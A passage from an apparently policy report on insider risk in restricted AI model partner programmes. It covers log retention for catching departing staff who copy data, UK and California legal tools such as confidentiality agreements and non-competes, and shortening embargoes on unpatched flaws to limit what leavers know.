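In simulations based on this curve, reviewing the final 60 days caught about 70% of last thefts, while reviewing only the final three weeks caught slightly more than 30%. Looking back more than about 130 days added little.

These windows affect how long logs should be kept. If the developer learns of a departure on the person's last day, its standard 30-day copy of the prompts would cover about 46% of last thefts on this curve. Anthropic's contractor terms require access logs to be kept for at least 90 days, which would cover about 84%. A partner that keeps its own logs for a year has ample records to search.

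The estimates are rough because the curve fitted the 26 cases poorly (a standard test gave p = 0.017). Every case also went through a US court, and notice periods are longer in some other countries, which could change when people steal. The database contains no honest leavers, so it can't show what share of leavers steal. An excerpt on InformIT from CERT's guide says that most of the thieves were scientists, engineers, programmers or salespeople, and that none was a system administrator. It adds that administrators may be stealing without being caught.

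The CERT cases also predate restricted models and concern material that people copied or carried out, which can leave a trace that remembering a flaw does not. CERT's advice is still useful for files. It suggests that the personnel department tell the technical staff about each departure, and that the technical staff then search for large emails from that person to outside addresses. For a restricted model, they could also look for new keys, bulk exports of transcripts, and downloads of findings from projects the person did not work on.

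Staff should agree to this review when they take the job, and the partner should apply it equally to every leaver. Otherwise a manager may use it to search for evidence against someone they dislike. Privacy law may also limit what the partner can read.

### What the law can do

The developer usually has no contract with Priya. It can require Harrow Lane to have one with her, but what that contract can achieve depends on where she works. The table compares California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, with England and Wales.

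| Legal tool | California | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Enforceable, unless it is so broad that it stops someone from working in their field | Enforceable for confidential information; without an express term, mainly trade secrets stay protected after someone leaves |
| Trade-secret law | Courts can order a person to stop misuse and pay damages, but will not assume that a new job must lead to misuse | Courts can order a person to stop misuse and pay damages |
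| Non-compete clause | Void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business | Enforceable if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary |
| Whistleblowing | The law protects employees who report suspected violations to a government agency | A contract cannot stop a worker from making a disclosure that the law protects |

A confidentiality agreement is the most useful of these tools because it can name what the person must keep secret. Priya's should cover unfixed flaws, working exploits and access arrangements, and her duty to keep each flaw secret should end when its details become public. A vague promise never to discuss the model would be harder to enforce and might make her afraid to have ordinary professional conversations.

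Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Harrow Lane's private testing tools could qualify. A flaw in public software is less likely to qualify, because anyone may lawfully discover it independently. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes researchers running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting identical bugs. If criminals exploited the flaw Priya knew about a month after she left, the firm would struggle to prove that she was their source.

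A non-compete clause would keep a departing employee away from a rival, but it wouldn't stop her from disclosing an unfixed software flaw. Garden leave, in which an English employer pays someone to stay at home during their notice period, is more useful. If her notice lasts three months and the maintainer fixes the flaw in one, her knowledge will be out of date before she starts her new job. The UK government consulted in late 2025 on restricting non-competes, so an English partner should check the current rules. Since 2024, California has refused to enforce non-competes that are void under its law, wherever they were signed, so an English clause may fail if the employee moves there.

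Courts can't take away the general skills that staff leave with. English judges have long distinguished an employer's trade secrets from the experience a worker gains on the job. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act bars a federal court from restricting someone's new employment merely because of what they know. Priya can therefore still use what she has learned about recognising which AI findings are real and asking for better ones.

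Departing staff must also remain free to report wrongdoing. The same US Act protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The partner should explain these rights in the exit letter.

The partner contract should expressly allow staff to report misuse directly to the developer, because laws that protect reports to public authorities may not cover reports to a private company. If an employee resigned because her manager had told testers to ignore their clients' limits, she might be the developer's only source of that information.

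### Making old knowledge worth less

Legal action is slow and depends on proof, so a developer gains more by making leavers' knowledge out of date. It can start with anything a leaver could guess or repeat. If test models always have addresses that follow the same pattern, a leaver can work out the next one, so the developer should vary the pattern. When someone leaves, partners should replace shared passwords and any code words that staff use to approve requests by telephone.

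Unpatched flaws need tighter control. The best precedent is linux-distros, a private mailing list through which makers of Linux-based operating systems learn of flaws before the public does. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out its rules. A flaw can be kept secret for at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. Members may tell only colleagues who need the information to fix the flaw or, in rare cases, to protect essential systems, and those colleagues must first accept the same terms. Each subscriber is a named individual with a personal encryption key, not a group address that new staff might inherit and old staff might keep. A member who leaks something must tell the list urgently, investigate, and report how far the information spread.

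The list's embargoes mostly stay within its 14-day limit. Openwall (2026) counted 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days and a mean of 8.6. At least one embargo ran past 14 days in nine of those ten months, though in four of the nine the longest overrun was less than a day. The longest embargo lasted 58 days and covered a report that was eventually labelled "AI slop". Other embargoes ended early. A Linux flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag was supposed to stay private for five days but became public after about four hours.

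A restricted model programme could not simply copy the 14-day limit. The list encourages reporters to contact a program's maintainers first so that a fix is ready, but many flaws that partners find have no fix yet. The programme could instead give maintainers 30 days to write a fix, then allow up to seven days to distribute it. Both periods have precedents. GNOME (2026), which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows a finished fix to wait for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The kernel's security team also cannot sign non-disclosure agreements, so a partner whose contract required one before any disclosure could not report a kernel flaw to the team.

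Some maintainers now doubt that flaws found with AI should stay secret at all. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote that their private processes were "bursting at the seams". Coopersmith (2026) later quoted Stanley as being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and pointed to Linux and DNS maintainers who seemed to agree. According to Tom's Hardware, Linux's documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly. GNOME rejected immediate disclosure as too extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressed to fix the flaw urgently.

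The case for immediate disclosure depends on other people having tools that can find the same flaw. A restricted model may be months ahead of those tools, so a short embargo on its findings could still give defenders a head start. But if 200 partners run that model on the same popular programs, several may find the same flaw, and each has staff who will leave. A flaw kept secret for 90 days is therefore more likely to leak than one kept secret for 30.

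Partners can reduce the number of secret flaws a leaver knows about by shortening the secrecy period and showing each flaw to fewer people. Suppose each partner in the invented programme finds two serious flaws a week in other people's software, keeps each one secret for 90 days and shows it to all 40 users. A typical leaver would then know about 26 flaws that are still secret (104 × 90 ÷ 365). If secrecy lasts only 37 days, with 30 to fix the flaw and seven to distribute the fix, the number falls to about 11. If only five of the 40 users also see each flaw, it falls to 1.3. Across 288 leavers, the two changes reduce the total from about 7,400 a year to about 380, counting a flaw once for each leaver who knows it. Fewer people can then help with each fix, so a partner should choose the five for their ability to repair or verify the flaw, not their seniority.
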